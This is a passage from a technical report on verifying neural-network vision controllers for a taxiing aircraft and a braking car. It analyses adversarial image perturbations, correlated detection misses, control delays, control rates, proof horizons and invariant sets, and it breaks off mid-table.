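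The team found that this worked because the alterations darkened the painted edge lines until they were hard to make out, and the aircraft crossed the centerline in a gap between two dashes, where the network had few other visual cues. When the team replayed the strategy from other points along the taxiway, only the runs that crossed between dashes reached the edge.

Random noise did far less harm. Even when the team tried 5,000 random alterations of each image at a limit of 0.035 and used the most effective one, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 m. Random changes mostly cancel. Suppose the rudder command depends equally on all 128 pixels, each with weight w, and each pixel changes by δ. If every change is designed to push the command the harmful way, the command shifts by 128wδ. If the signs are random, the typical shift is √128 × wδ, or 11 times less, and even the best of 5,000 tries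 typically reaches only a third of the designed shift. The controller's preprocessing also smooths out independent noise by averaging the 16 brightest pixels of each block of 256. Ordinary pixel noise is therefore unlikely to cause such a failure. Worn edge lines or a long puddle are more plausible causes because they change many pixels in a coordinated way.

Katz and colleagues later proved a theorem that covers only images the generator can produce, so these failures don't contradict it. They left the combination of scene variation and noise to future work.

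### Allowing for every nearby image

The direct way to combine them is to add a noise term n to the joined network:

h(x, z, n) = C(G(x, z) + n), with every pixel of n between −ε and ε

The latent variables z still account for the scene, and n accounts for the camera. The later proof by Ma and colleagues, described earlier, is of this type, but it limits the overall distance between images rather than the change in each pixel. They introduced their margin to cover the surrogate's errors. The proof doesn't depend on why a real image differs from a generated one, so the margin also covers camera noise if it is large enough for both together.

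This repair requires a large allowance because the proof has to assume that the alteration is designed rather than random. By the calculation above, the allowance for the taxiing network is about 11 times what typical noise would need. For a color image of 32 × 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, it is 55 times as large as typical noise would need.

Splitting the grid into smaller cells doesn't help much either. A smaller cell contains fewer states and so fewer noiseless pictures, but the noise around each picture stays the same size. Geng and colleagues observed a similar effect with latent variables. In their comparison, the GAN's reachable sets stayed wide even for starting sets only 1% as wide as the full one.

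For the taxiing controller, a realistic ε probably makes the theorem false, in which case no algorithm can prove it. Julian and colleagues found failing runs at 0.028 per pixel, and the surrogate in the proof typically differs from the simulator's images by 0.041 per pixel, even before camera noise is added. This conclusion is somewhat uncertain because their search used X-Plane's images and a slightly different steering law. Below 0.028 the theorem may be true, but a search that finds no failures does not prove it.

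A limit on how much each pixel can change is also a poor way to model blur. If blur smears a white line over two pixels, each may change by half the line's contrast, perhaps 0.2. A limit of 0.2 on every pixel would also allow images in which the line is missing or somewhere else. Blur is better described by its own variable, such as the length of the smear.

In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) train a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. The training images include copies with altered brightness, motion blur, rotation and shifts. They then join the reconstructing network to the controller and check a whole region of the compressed numbers at once, for example that every picture of a left-hand bend produces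 a command to steer left. This covers realistic disturbances that a pixel limit handles poorly. However, the check treats each image separately and includes no vehicle model, so it doesn't show what happens when slightly wrong commands follow one another. The guarantee also covers only reconstructed images, so, as with any other surrogate, it may not hold for real camera images.

### Bounding the estimate instead of the pixels

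The image affects the loop only through the controller's position estimate, so a proof can bound the error of that estimate without modeling the pixels. The perception contracts of the previous section do this. If a contract's error bound is wide enough to include estimates made from noisy or blurred images or with a miscalibrated camera, it covers all those sources of error without a separate model of each.

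For the taxiing aircraft, the cost of such a bound is easy to calculate. Let the position estimate be wrong by at most a meters and the heading estimate by at most b degrees. For small deviations and one steering update a second, the equations of the dynamics model keep an aircraft that starts on the centerline within about

a + 0.59b meters

of it, even if the errors vary in the most harmful way. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, that is 1.1 m, inside Boeing's limit of 1.5 m. The formula is the same as for constant errors, because this loop hardly overshoots, and a varying error therefore has little to exploit. In a loop that swings back and forth, a well-timed varying error could do much more damage than a constant one.

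Justifying a and b is difficult. The contracts described earlier estimated them from samples. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) shows how to prove a related bound for single images. The networks it studies mark keypoints, recognizable points on an object such as a parked airplane, from which other software can calculate the camera's position. The method considers every possible mixture of one picture and several altered copies. An optimization program searches for a mixture that moves the keypoints further than a stated limit. If it finds none, the limit holds for every mixture. If it finds one, the result is inconclusive, because the program over-approximates what the network can output.

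Luo and Liu limited the keypoint errors jointly, because the later calculation depends on their combined effect. This let them prove robustness under strict limits where checking each keypoint separately failed. Users choose the altered copies that define which images a proof covers, so they could include a blurred or underexposed copy without also admitting every speckled image at the same pixel distance from the original. But each proof covers only variations of a single picture. A closed-loop proof would need such a bound for the pictures taken in every state the vehicle can reach, and would then have to convert keypoint errors into position errors.

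### Twenty misses in a row

Both repairs are worst-case because they let the error take any permitted value at every step. This includes a constant error, so the proof also covers a twisted camera, provided the resulting error stays within the bound.

A probability estimate does not have this protection, because somebody has to decide how the error in one frame relates to the error in the next. Suppose a detector fails to notice a stationary car in 1% of frames. At 20 frames a second, 20 misses in a row last one second, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 20 m without braking. The probability that the next 20 frames are all misses depends almost entirely on how misses cluster:

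| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Probability of 20 misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent frames) | 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 50% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 90% | 1.4 × 10⁻³ |
| 100% (one cause lasts throughout) | 10⁻² |

The miss rate is 1% in every row, so a test on shuffled single images cannot distinguish the rows. Real causes of misses, such as glare, a dirty lens or an unusual paint color, tend to last for many frames, so the row that assumes independent misses is the least plausible for a camera.

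The same is true of position errors, though the effect is smaller. If the taxiing network's position estimate is off by a constant 0.5 m, the aircraft settles 0.5 m from the centerline. If the estimate instead has an independent error each second with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the errors mostly cancel, and the aircraft wanders by about 0.14 m.

Assuming that alterations to the image are independent can reverse which failure looks more likely. Julian and colleagues multiplied the likelihoods of the alterations at successive steps, which is correct if they are independent. This makes the failure with 11 alterations of size 0.040 about 10¹² times as likely as the one with 26 alterations of size 0.028, because the longer run needs more unlikely events. But if one lasting cause, such as worn paint, sets the size of the disturbance for the whole run, its likelihood counts only once, and the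 weaker disturbance is about 60 times as likely as the stronger one. An engineer who relied on the published ranking would then guard against the less likely failure. Neither ratio is in the paper, but both follow from its published log-likelihoods.

### Conservative perception models

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaces each probability with an interval to make probability estimates safer. In the paper's example, the camera does less than in the braking benchmark, because a detector only reports whether there is an obstacle ahead. When it reports one, a control law chooses no braking, light braking or full braking from the distance and speed, both error-free in its formulas. When the detector misses the obstacle, the car doesn't brake.

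They build the model of the detector in three steps.

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins, for example 5 m wide.
2. For each bin, count how often the detector noticed the obstacle in test images, and compute a confidence interval for its detection probability. To be 95% confident in all the intervals together, each of m bins may have an error chance of only 5%/m.
3. Widen each interval, because detection probability also changes within a bin. A smooth curve fitted to all the data gives an estimate of that change, which they subtract from the bottom of the interval and add to the top.

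A program then combines these intervals with a model of the car to compute the lowest and highest possible probabilities of stopping safely. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, with the chosen confidence, the true probability lies between these bounds if the widening in step 3 is at least as large as the real change within each bin. They say this condition largely held in their case studies and leave its theory to later work.

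They first tested the method on an artificial detector whose detection probability they knew exactly: 18% at 50 m, 50% at 35 m and 92% at 10 m. Across a 5 m bin centered on 35 m, the probability falls from 56% to 44%, so step 3 widens that bin's interval by about 12 percentage points at each end. With this widening, the computed range contained the observed safety probability at every bin width they tried, rather than only for very small bins.

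They repeated the test in CARLA with YOLO11, a widely used object detector, and a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. To measure detection, they drove toward the Prius 500 times at a constant 6 m/s from about 210 m away, which gave 181,000 images. They then ran the braking system 500 times, starting 50 m away at 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 of those runs, so with 95% confidence the true crash probability is between 62% and 70%. The full method's range contained the corresponding safety probabilities, 30% to 38%, at every bin width. An earlier approach, which uses the measured detection rates without any interval, did not produce a range that contained them at any bin width.

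The intervals correct for limited data and overly coarse bins, both real sources of false confidence, but not for dependence between frames. The model's detection probability depends only on the current state, so a miss in one frame doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. Suppose the interval for a 1% miss rate extends up to 2%. The model's highest probability for 20 misses in a row is then 0.02²⁰, or about 10⁻³⁴, far below the 1% that a lasting cause would give.

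Dependence between images from the same run also affects the confidence intervals. At 6 m/s, each run contributes about nine images to a 5 m bin, or about 4,300 images over 500 runs. If the nine images from a run always gave the same result, the bin would hold only 500 independent observations, and its confidence interval should be about three times as wide. The test runs were also driven at constant speed, so they didn't include the nose dip that tilts the camera during braking.

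The agreement in CARLA is good evidence that the method works for that obstacle and starting point, but weaker evidence that it would work for a braking system safe enough to use. When two runs in three end in a crash, ordinary misses account for most of the crashes. A good braking system rarely crashes, and the few crashes it has are more likely to come from long, unbroken series of misses, to which this model assigns a probability near zero.

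A model could represent such series with an extra variable, such as a "detector impaired" flag that tends to keep its value from one frame to the next. The flag would only double the number of states, but engineers would have to use data from whole runs rather than single frames to estimate how often the impairment occurs. If they saw no impairment in 500 runs, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that it occurs in fewer than about 0.6% of runs.

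## Ignored delays and convenient control rates

A detector that misses a stationary car for one second delays braking by one second. Even when the detector misses nothing, there is a shorter delay while the camera exposes and sends an image, the computer processes it, and the brakes build up force. The equation for one turn of the loop, x′ = f(x, C(P(x, e))), leaves out all of these delays. Cai and colleagues define the loop so that the controller receives an image of the present state and its command takes effect immediately.

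### Period, latency, lag and jitter

Four quantities describe the timing of a control loop:

- The control period is the time between one command and the next. It is 0.05 s for the braking car and 1 s for the taxiing aircraft.
- Latency is the time from the exposure of an image to the command that the controller computes from it.
- Actuator lag is the time that the brakes or the steering take to carry out a command.
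- Jitter is the unevenness of the other three from one cycle to the next.

A short period does not imply a short latency. A computer that processes three images at once, each at a different stage, can issue a command every 0.05 s even though each image takes 0.15 s to process. Adding more processors in parallel shortens the period, but every command is still based on an image taken 0.15 s earlier.

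The proofs for both running examples model the period and set the other three quantities to zero. In the taxiing benchmark, as Akinwande and colleagues describe it, the controller updates the steering angle once a second and holds it in between. Just before each update, the aircraft is steering by an image almost a second old, and the proof accounts for this delay. The method in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) likewise computes the command from the state at the start of each control period and holds it while the vehicle moves, with no latency.

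Modeling a particular control period is a restriction, and anybody can check whether a vehicle's controller runs at that rate. Leaving out latency and lag is an idealization, because no vehicle is free of delays. Adding "for a vehicle without delays" to the theorem would turn this omission into a restriction only formally.

### Braking 0.3 seconds late

How much this matters depends on the vehicle. The figures here and in the taxiing example below are this report's own calculations from published constants.

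The modeled car slows at a₀ = 2.53 m/s² with the brakes off, and full braking adds a₁ = 5.40 m/s². Suppose that latency and brake lag together come to 0.3 s, a value chosen for illustration. At 20 m/s, the car rolls 5.9 m before the brakes start to work. It would have covered most of that distance anyway while braking, so the increase in stopping distance is smaller. For a delay τ it is

(vτ − a₀τ²/2) × a₁/(a₀ + a₁)

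The stopping distance grows by the distance rolled during the delay (5.9 m) times the brakes' share of the total deceleration (0.68). The increase is about 4.0 m, from 25.2 m to 29.2 m, or nearly seven of the benchmark's 0.6 m cells. If the brakes instead start at once but build up gradually, with a time constant of 0.3 s, the increase is 3.8 m, so the exact form of the lag matters little.

The benchmark's controller is meant to stop the car 1 to 3 m short of the obstacle. Without the delay, a car that begins full braking 27.2 m away would stop 2 m short. With the delay, it would hit the obstacle at about 5.6 m/s. A car that has been braking gently is less at risk because it can brake harder when the distance shrinks faster than expected. The delay is therefore most dangerous when the car already needs nearly all of its braking force.

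With no delay, even full braking cannot prevent a collision from states covering an area of about 3,150 grid cells. A delay of 0.3 s increases that area to about 3,650 cells. Akinwande and colleagues found collisions from 3,464 cells and proved the rest safe. At least 180 of the cells proved safe would therefore contain states from which the delayed car crashes, whatever its controller does.

Two features of the model change these numbers slightly. The position update holds the speed constant during each step, which overstates the stopping distance by half a step's travel, or 0.5 m at 20 m/s. That offsets about 0.04 s of delay. The suspiciously large a₀ has the opposite effect, because it slows the car before the brakes take effect. With a₀ = 0.42 m/s², the same 0.3 s delay would add 5.5 m.

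### Steering two seconds late

The taxiing aircraft tolerates much longer delays. For small deviations, exact position estimates and angles in degrees, the dynamics model reduces to

p′ = 0.087θ and θ′ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

where the prime here stands for the rate of change per second. If the steering responds T seconds late, the right-hand side of the second equation uses the values of p and θ from T seconds ago. At the longest delay the loop can tolerate, the aircraft swings from side to side without the swings growing or shrinking. Inserting such a swing, with angular frequency ω, into the equations gives

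ω⁴ = (0.44ω)² + 0.065², so ω ≈ 0.46 per second

T = arctan(0.44ω/0.065)/ω ≈ 2.7 s

where 0.065 is 0.74 × 0.087. One full swing takes 13.6 s, and the loop goes unstable when the steering lags by about a fifth of that. This calculation assumes that the steering adjusts continuously. Updating once a second makes each command half a second old on average, which leaves about 2.2 s for latency and lag.

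The next table follows an aircraft that starts 10 m off center, pointing straight ahead, with one steering update a second.

| Latency plus lag | Distance from the centerline after 16 s |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2 m |
| 1 s | 0.4 m |
| 2 s | About 3 m, still swinging |
| 3 s | The swings keep growing |

A one-second delay hardly matters here. With a two-second delay the loop is stable, but the aircraft is still outside Boeing's 1.5 m limit after 16 seconds. Starting states near the runway's edge are more sensitive to delay. An aircraft pointing 10° outward drifts 0.87 m toward the edge for every second before the steering responds, so it can leave the runway even if the loop is stable.

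Katz and colleagues don't state the units of the two gains, so the choice of degrees is an inference. It matters because in radians, the law would command an aircraft 10 m off center to turn its wheel by 7.4 radians, more than a full circle. The loop would also tolerate only 0.12 s of delay, so the published controller, which updates once a second, could not keep the aircraft near the centerline, yet it does. Julian and colleagues' earlier steering law for the same aircraft takes meters and degrees, and weights them in nearly the same proportion.

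Delay affects the two vehicles so differently because its effect depends on how long it is relative to the maneuver. The car needs 2.5 s to stop from 20 m/s and cannot recover distance lost at the start. The aircraft takes more than ten seconds to return to the centerline and can correct a late command with the next one.

### Slowing the controller to help the proof

Cai and colleagues ran the braking car's controller more slowly, although engineers would normally run it faster to reduce delay. At the original 20 images a second, their best method left more than a third of the grid undecided, so they tried the same controller at 10 and 5 images a second.

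| Control rate | Cells with a collision in simulation | Cells proved safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Hz | 3,463 | 2,669 | 38.7% |
| 10 Hz | 3,521 | 5,739 | 7.4% |
| 5 Hz | 3,617 | 6,035 | 3.5% |

(These rows follow the main text of the paper. The table in its appendix appears to have the labels for 5 and 20 Hz swapped.)

The slower controllers are slightly worse. The number of cells with a simulated collision rises by 1.7% at 10 Hz and by 4.4% at 5 Hz, yet the number of cells proved safe more than doubles. Cai and colleagues call this counterintuitive and attribute it to the padding that the program adds each time it returns to whole grid cells. A slower controller needs fewer steps to cover the same time, so the program adds padding less often.

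Their results fit this explanation closely. They ran each controller with three methods, which return to the grid after every one, two or three control periods. Sorting all nine results by the time between returns gives:

| Time between returns to the grid | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0 (20 Hz) |
| 0.10 s | 384 (20 Hz), 390 (10 Hz) |
| 0.15 s | 2,669 (20 Hz) |
| 0.20 s | 2,892 (10 Hz), 2,859 (5 Hz) |
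| 0.30 s | 5,739 (10 Hz) |
| 0.40 s | 5,883 (5 Hz) |
| 0.60 s | 6,035 (5 Hz) |

When two control rates appear in the same row, their counts are nearly equal. The time between returns predicts the proof's outcome much better than the control rate does.

The size of the cells explains why such short intervals do so badly. As the nearly stationary car showed earlier, rounding to whole cells can keep the computed speed from ever falling. This happens whenever the car loses less than 0.3 m/s, the speed range of one cell, between two returns. To get out of the cell within 0.05 s, the car has to brake at 6 m/s² or more. With 0.10 s between returns it needs 3 m/s², and with 0.15 s only 2 m/s². The modeled car slows at 2.53 m/s² even with its brakes off, so from 0.15 s onward its computed speed always falls. (The large a₀ helps the proof here. With a₀ = 0.42 m/s², a car that coasts would need 0.71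 s between returns, longer than any interval in the table.)

A proof at 5 Hz is valid for a car whose controller runs at 5 Hz, and an engineer could install that controller and accept the 154 additional cells with a collision. The proof does not cover a car that runs the same network at 20 Hz. More frequent commands usually help, but the faster controller also uses images that the slower one never receives, and the network's output may be wrong for one of them.

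The simulations also leave out part of the effect of a slow controller. Every modeled run begins with a fresh image, but a real car may enter the initial set just after the camera has taken one and then continue under the old command for almost a full period. If that command did not apply the brakes, the formula above gives additional stopping distances at 20 m/s of up to 0.7 m at 20 Hz and up to 2.7 m at 5 Hz.

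This compromise is no longer necessary for the gray images, because Akinwande and colleagues have settled every cell of the grid at 20 Hz. They settled more than half of the safe cells by computing backward from the collision states and meeting the forward computation partway, so neither computation's padding built up over the full run. Cai and colleagues' proofs for the released attention controller still apply only at 10 Hz.

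### Continuous control

The taxiing benchmark shows the same conflict between control rate and proof. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues computed the share of the grid from which they could prove the aircraft stays on the runway, for several fixed control rates and for a controller that adjusts the steering continuously.

| Steering updates | Share of the grid shown safe |
|---|---|
| 1 per second | 90% |
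| 2 per second | 89% |
| 10 per second | 76% |
| 100 per second | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |

Running at 100 updates a second doesn't make the aircraft dangerous. Between updates, an aircraft pointing 10° off the runway direction moves 9 mm sideways, while a grid cell is 17 cm wide, so the rounding error is much larger than the motion, as it was for the braking car.

With continuous control there are no separate steps to count, so ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues had to use a different method. Programs that compute reachable sets for differential equations need a simple formula for the steering, whereas tools for neural networks handle one input and one output at a time. The linear formulas mentioned earlier, which stand in for the joined network, bridge this gap. The team built them cell by cell:

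1. Simulate the aircraft from random states in the cell, draw a region around the states where these runs start and end, and enlarge it somewhat.
2. Fit the formula to the network's steering commands in that region, and set its uncertainty to the biggest gap found.
3. Compute where the aircraft can go in one time step under any command that the formula and its uncertainty allow. If it can leave the region during the step, enlarge the region and repeat.
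4. Record which cells the aircraft can reach from this one.

The resulting map of cells and transitions shows which starting cells could lead off the runway and whether the aircraft settles near the centerline. The time step no longer has to match a control period, so the program can let the aircraft move a useful distance before rounding to whole cells. This is why continuous control does better in the table than 10 updates a second.

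The 84% figure depends on the uncertainty in step 2 being large enough. The team tried to confirm this with two verification tools, one with a 12-hour time limit. For around 80% of the cells, the tools neither confirmed nor refuted it. Most of the remaining checks succeeded, but a few found commands about 5% outside the allowed margin. Widening the margins by 10% lowered the verified share only to 83%, but the outcome of the checks stayed about the same. The continuous result is therefore well supported but not fully proven for most of the grid.

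A real computer needs some time to process each image, and the amount varies with its other work. Fixed-rate and continuous control models both leave out this delay. At a fixed rate, the controller receives each image exactly on schedule and acts on it immediately. Under continuous control, the time between images also shrinks to zero, so the camera and the network would have to work infinitely fast. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues acknowledge that practical systems run at neither a fixed nor a continuous frequency, and leave variable timing to future work.

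Proofs for the shortest and longest periods also don't cover periods in between, or a period that changes from step to step. A loop that is safe with a fixed period of either 0.05 s or 0.1 s can be unsafe when the two alternate, for the same reason that alternating sun and shade could destabilize the invented system described earlier. To cover jitter, a proof has to allow any period within a stated range at every step.

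### Storing past commands in the state

A delay invalidates the model's basic form, because distance and speed alone no longer determine what happens next. Two cars, both 30 m from the obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s, will behave differently if one has already sent a braking command that has yet to take effect.

The standard repair is to add the commands still on their way to the state. A delay of 0.3 s at 20 commands a second is six control periods, so the state becomes (x, u₁, …, u₆), where u₁ is the newest command and u₆ the oldest. One turn of the loop is then

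(x, u₁, …, u₆) → (f(x, u₆), C(P(x, e)), u₁, …, u₅)

The vehicle carries out the oldest command, the others move up one place, and the new command joins the end of the queue. The next state of the enlarged system again depends only on its present state and surroundings, so every method for computing reachable sets applies to it. If the actual delay is six periods, the model now includes it.

Modeling the delay adds six variables. On a grid that divides each variable into 100 parts, this raises the number of cells from 10,000 to 10¹⁶. At 5 Hz, the same delay lasts one and a half periods and needs only two stored commands, which gives 10⁸ cells. A slow controller therefore makes the delay easier to represent and the proof easier to finish, so researchers have one more temptation to choose the rate for the sake of the proof.

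Some delays need fewer variables. If the brakes respond at once but build up force gradually, the only extra variable needed is the current braking force b, updated by b ← b + (Δt/τ)(u − b), which gives 10⁶ cells. The network's part of the computation need not grow even when past commands are stored, because the image depends on the present distance and not on those commands. A program that bounds the command separately for each cell of distance and speed can reuse those bounds for every queue of stored commands. The extra cells add work only to the calculation of where the vehicle goes next.

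A proof can also account for latency without a new variable by treating it as an error in the obstacle's distance. At 20 m/s, an image that is 0.2 s old shows the obstacle about 4 m too far away. The proof can let the surrogate render the obstacle anywhere from its true distance to 4.2 m beyond it, with the extra 0.2 m allowing for a slightly higher speed when the camera took the image. This is conservative for any latency up to 0.2 s, including jitter within that limit. But it ignores the connection between successive images, which may leave more cells undecided, and it does not cover a slow build-up of braking force.

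### Proofs with late or missing commands

Storing past commands is easier when there are only a few to choose from. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) does this for an aircraft collision-avoidance system without a camera. Once a second, neural networks choose one of nine instructions to the pilot, such as "do not climb" or "descend at least 1,500 feet per minute". The state consists of the other aircraft's relative altitude, the pilot's own climb rate, the time until the two aircraft meet horizontally, and the previous instruction. The other aircraft flies level. The system fails if the two aircraft are within 100 feet vertically when they meet horizontally.

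The proof starts 40 seconds before the two aircraft meet, with "clear of conflict" as the previous instruction. It succeeded for every altitude difference and climb rate in the model when the pilot responded at once and acceleration stayed within stated limits. Julian and Kochenderfer then allowed a pilot delay of up to three seconds. Their program kept track of the most recent instructions and let the pilot follow any of them at each step, which covers irregular delays as well as constant ones. The set of reachable states then overlapped the collision region, so the proof failed.

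An overlap alone could be a product of over-approximation, but the paper also describes how the failure could happen. The system tells the pilot of an aircraft slightly below another to descend, but the pilot is still climbing and ends up above the other aircraft. The system then tells the pilot to climb, just as the pilot begins to follow the earlier instruction to descend. This can repeat until the two aircraft meet.

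They changed the controller because a better algorithm would not have removed this problem. The controller may now reverse the direction of its instructions only once, and the program also counts reversals. With this rule the proof succeeds again, even with a three-second delay. The delay model was useful because it exposed a design flaw that the proof without delay had missed. Extending the method to the braking car would be harder, because its brake command can take any value between 0 and 1. Rounding the command to a few levels would make the queue manageable, but then either the proof would have to allow for the rounding or the car's controller would have to use the same levels.

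Some commands never arrive in time. *SAW* (2020) is a tool for systems in which a computer may occasionally miss a deadline. The user specifies that at most m out of any K consecutive deadlines are missed, and the tool tries to prove safety for unlimited time under every pattern the rule permits. Such a rule adds little to the state. If the computer may miss at most one of any five consecutive deadlines, the last five have only six possible patterns, either no miss or one miss in any of the five positions. The tool is not specific to cameras, and its system model assumes perfect sensors and actuators.

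At 20 m/s, a single missed deadline makes the braking car travel at most about 0.7 m farther, slightly more than one cell. Several misses in a row add several times that distance, so the rule has to hold on the actual computer. Engineers would need evidence that a heavy workload or an overheated processor cannot cause a longer series of misses, much as they need evidence about long series of missed detections.

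*Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) aims for certificates that hold for any delay. It relies on Metzler matrices, in which no off-diagonal entry is negative. Roughly speaking, this means that an increase in one variable never pushes another down, and the stability of such systems often does not depend on the delay. The taxiing loop is not such a system, because an aircraft that is too far to the right has to turn left, which puts −0.74 off the diagonal. No other method could certify this loop for every delay, because it becomes unstable beyond about 2.7 s. The braking car hits the obstacle if the delay is long enough. For both vehicles, a theorem that includes delay therefore has to state the longest delay it allows, and engineers can compare that number with time stamps on the vehicle's images, commands and measured responses.

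## Small sets of starting states and short horizons

A closed-loop theorem also specifies the vehicle's starting states and the length of time the proof covers. Geng and colleagues, for example, start a car at 6 to 6.4 m/s, 6 to 8 m from a stationary car, and follow it for 20 steps of 0.1 s. These starting states cover about 0.04% of the 60 m by 30 m/s braking grid used by Cai and colleagues, an area smaller than five of its 10,000 cells.

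A small initial set is a restriction, not an error, because it removes cases and leaves the theorem true of the rest. The word "starting" is also less limiting than it sounds. The dynamics model computes the next state from the present one alone, so the theorem applies whenever the vehicle is in the initial set, even if it has been driving for an hour. (This breaks down if the state omits something that matters, such as a braking command still on its way.)

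The theorem is misleading when someone relies on it for a vehicle outside the set. This risk also appears in the survey of 104 papers described earlier.

### How a vehicle ends up outside the set

Even in ordinary driving, a car can miss the set of starting states that a theorem covers. Suppose a car 30 m from an obstacle brakes evenly from 20 m/s to stop 2 m short. Between 8 m and 6 m from the obstacle, its speed falls from 9.3 to 7.6 m/s, so it never enters Geng and colleagues' box of starting states, and their theorem doesn't cover the end of this emergency stop. If the car starts braking at 60 m instead, it passes through the box about 7.5 m from the obstacle, so the theorem covers the end of that gentler stop.

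A handover can also begin outside the set of starting states. If a pilot switches on the taxiing controller while the aircraft points 15° away from the runway direction, the convergence proof does not apply, because it covers only headings within 10° of that direction.

A restart is more dangerous because the vehicle keeps moving while the software is down. In the braking model, a car 35 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s can stop with nearly 10 m to spare. If the controller restarts and the car coasts for one second, it ends up 16 m from the obstacle, moving at 17.5 m/s, and needs 19 m to stop.

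Pushes are easier to deal with, although neither benchmark models them. If a gust moves the aircraft from one state in the initial set to another, the theorem applies again from the new state. A large initial set therefore makes up for some of the missing disturbances if they are occasional. Geng and colleagues' initial box spans only 0.4 m/s in speed, so a small bump could knock the car out of it.

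### What a short horizon leaves out

A bounded-horizon proof shows that nothing bad happens within K steps, which can be a weak claim if little could have happened in that time. Geng and colleagues also verify a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. The pole starts 3.4° to 6.9° from upright and must stay within 12° for 20 steps of 0.02 s, or 0.4 seconds. With the standard constants for this problem and a controller that does nothing, a pole that starts at rest at 3.4° would lean only about 8° after 0.4 seconds, so the theorem would still hold for such starts. The largest starting angles do need control, since an uncontrolled pole could pass 20°.

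The 2-second braking horizon is better chosen, because Geng and colleagues set it to cover a full stop. However, their formula checks distances but not speed. It requires that the car never collide and that it be at most 3.5 m from the obstacle at the last step. A car that starts 8 m away at 6 m/s and slows by a constant 2.15 m/s² meets both conditions. At the last step it is 9 cm from the obstacle and still moving at 1.7 m/s, so it hits the obstacle one step later. The trained controller might never brake so weakly at that distance, but the formula doesn't rule it out. Requiring zero speed at the last step would fix this.

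The choice of horizon can also decide whether a proof succeeds. Cai and colleagues tested a less thoroughly trained taxiing controller, with the aircraft starting on one side of the centerline and pointing straight ahead or back toward it. The older method of Katz and colleagues failed to prove the controller safe because the computed set of possible positions spread beyond the taxiway after 15 seconds. The same computation with a 14-second horizon would have counted as a success. Two more precise methods proved this controller safe, so the older method failed because it overestimated where the aircraft could go.

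### Invariant sets

A safety proof that uses an invariant set with no unsafe states has no time limit. To confirm that a set is invariant, a program only needs to check that a single step from any state in the set ends in the set, for every permitted image and disturbance, because the next step then starts from the same set.

The taxiing proof of Katz and colleagues starts from every position on the runway and every heading within 10° of straight, which together fill about 5,000 of the grid's 16,384 cells. The reachable set then shrinks toward the centerline and stops changing after 16 seconds. Each set depends only on the one before, so the set stays the same from then on.

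Cai and colleagues repeated the computation with the older method and two sharper ones:

| Method | Time until the set stops changing | Cells in the final set |
|---|---|---|
| Method of Katz and colleagues | 22 s | 661 |
| One control period at a time | 22 s | 383 |
| Two control periods at a time | 26 s | 240 |

It is unclear why the time is 22 seconds in the first row but 16 in the original paper. The most precise method probably takes longest because its set keeps shrinking after padding has stopped the other methods' sets from shrinking. Its final set is also the most useful, since it confines the aircraft to 1.5% of the grid.

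An aircraft can leave the runway briefly and still converge. Even with perfect position estimates, an aircraft that starts right at the edge and points 10° outward would roll about 0.4 m past the edge before turning back. Katz and colleagues therefore include these outward-pointing starts in the convergence proof but leave them out, as inconclusive, of the proof that the aircraft stays on the runway. With perfect estimates, they make up less than 1% of the initial set, but it is wrong to say that both properties hold "from anywhere on the runway".

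Checking a proposed invariant set can be fast, but finding a suitable one is usually harder. The method in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) took seconds to check sets for two-layer networks with 32 to 1,024 neurons per layer, while a check without its decomposition ran for more than an hour on the larger networks. For one network, the proposed set was not invariant. This doesn't show that the system is unsafe, because another set might work.

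### Chaining proofs

Joining several proofs is another way to extend a short horizon. The first shows that every run from set A stays safe and reaches set B within a stated time. The second does the same from B to C. The chain holds only if the end set of each proof lies inside the start set of the next. Suppose one proof brings an aircraft to within 4 m of the centerline, and the next starts from within 3 m. The first proof allows the aircraft to end at 3.5 m, but the second doesn't cover that position. Fixing this requires a smaller end set in the first proof or a larger start set in the second. If the last end set lies inside the first start set, the proofs can be applied repeatedly, so they cover unlimited time.

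Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, used chaining for a simulated racing car that navigates by laser distance measurements. They built tracks from five kinds of segment: straight, left, right, sharp left and sharp right. They proved that the car crosses each kind of segment safely from an entry region to an exit region, and that every exit region leads into the entry region of any segment that may follow. The car therefore completes any track made of these segments, in any order. They verified the segments separately because padding accumulates with every step, which made long proofs infeasible, and because an invariant set for the whole task would have been hard to find.

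The car has a separate controller for each kind of segment, and another network chooses between them. This network can be wrong, for example when a sharp turn looks like a straight because its far wall is still out of the laser's range. The proofs include this network, so they also cover runs in which it picks the wrong controller.

The grid methods for taxiing and braking also chain short analyses together, starting a new one each time the program rounds up to whole cells. This rounding guarantees that each end set fits into the next start set, but it also adds the padding that made many of the braking proofs fail.

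A chain can carry probabilities instead of certainties. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divide a taxiing run into scenarios, each with one lighting condition and a fixed number of steps. Boeing's TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones, so pooling the two would describe neither. For each scenario, they compute a list b, which gives the probability of failure from each starting state, and a table A, which gives the probability of ending in each other state without failing. For two scenarios in a row, the failure probabilities are

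b₁ + A₁b₂

The first term covers failing in the first scenario, and the second covers surviving it and failing in the second.

This lets an engineer calculate the initial condition instead of choosing it. If x gives the probability of starting in each state, the run fails with probability x·b. An engineer who accepts a failure probability of at most 1% can use any starting distribution with x·b ≤ 0.01. The method has a weakness described earlier. It treats perception errors at successive steps as independent once the state is known, but real errors tend to persist.

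### What an undecided cell means

Different papers label the same result for a cell differently.

| What the program has found | Akinwande and colleagues | Geng and colleagues |
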